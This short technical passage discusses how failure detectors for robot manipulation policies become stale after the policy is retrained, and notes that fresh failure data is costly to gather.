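Labels become less useful when engineers retrain the policy. Suppose the old policy always failed once the nut sat crooked in the gripper, but the new one has learned to put the nut down and pick it up again. The old rollouts' labels still correctly record what happened, but training on them now teaches the detector to stop a robot that would have recovered. The new policy's embeddings may also differ from those the detector was trained on. An engineer can run the stored images through the new policy to get new embeddings, but this doesn't show what the new policy would have done next.

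None of these studies measured how quickly a detector gets worse as its policy changes. The VLA-TuG paper points out that its detector trains in 6.8 seconds, so retraining it after every update is easy. Collecting new failures takes much longer, and longer still as the policy improves.
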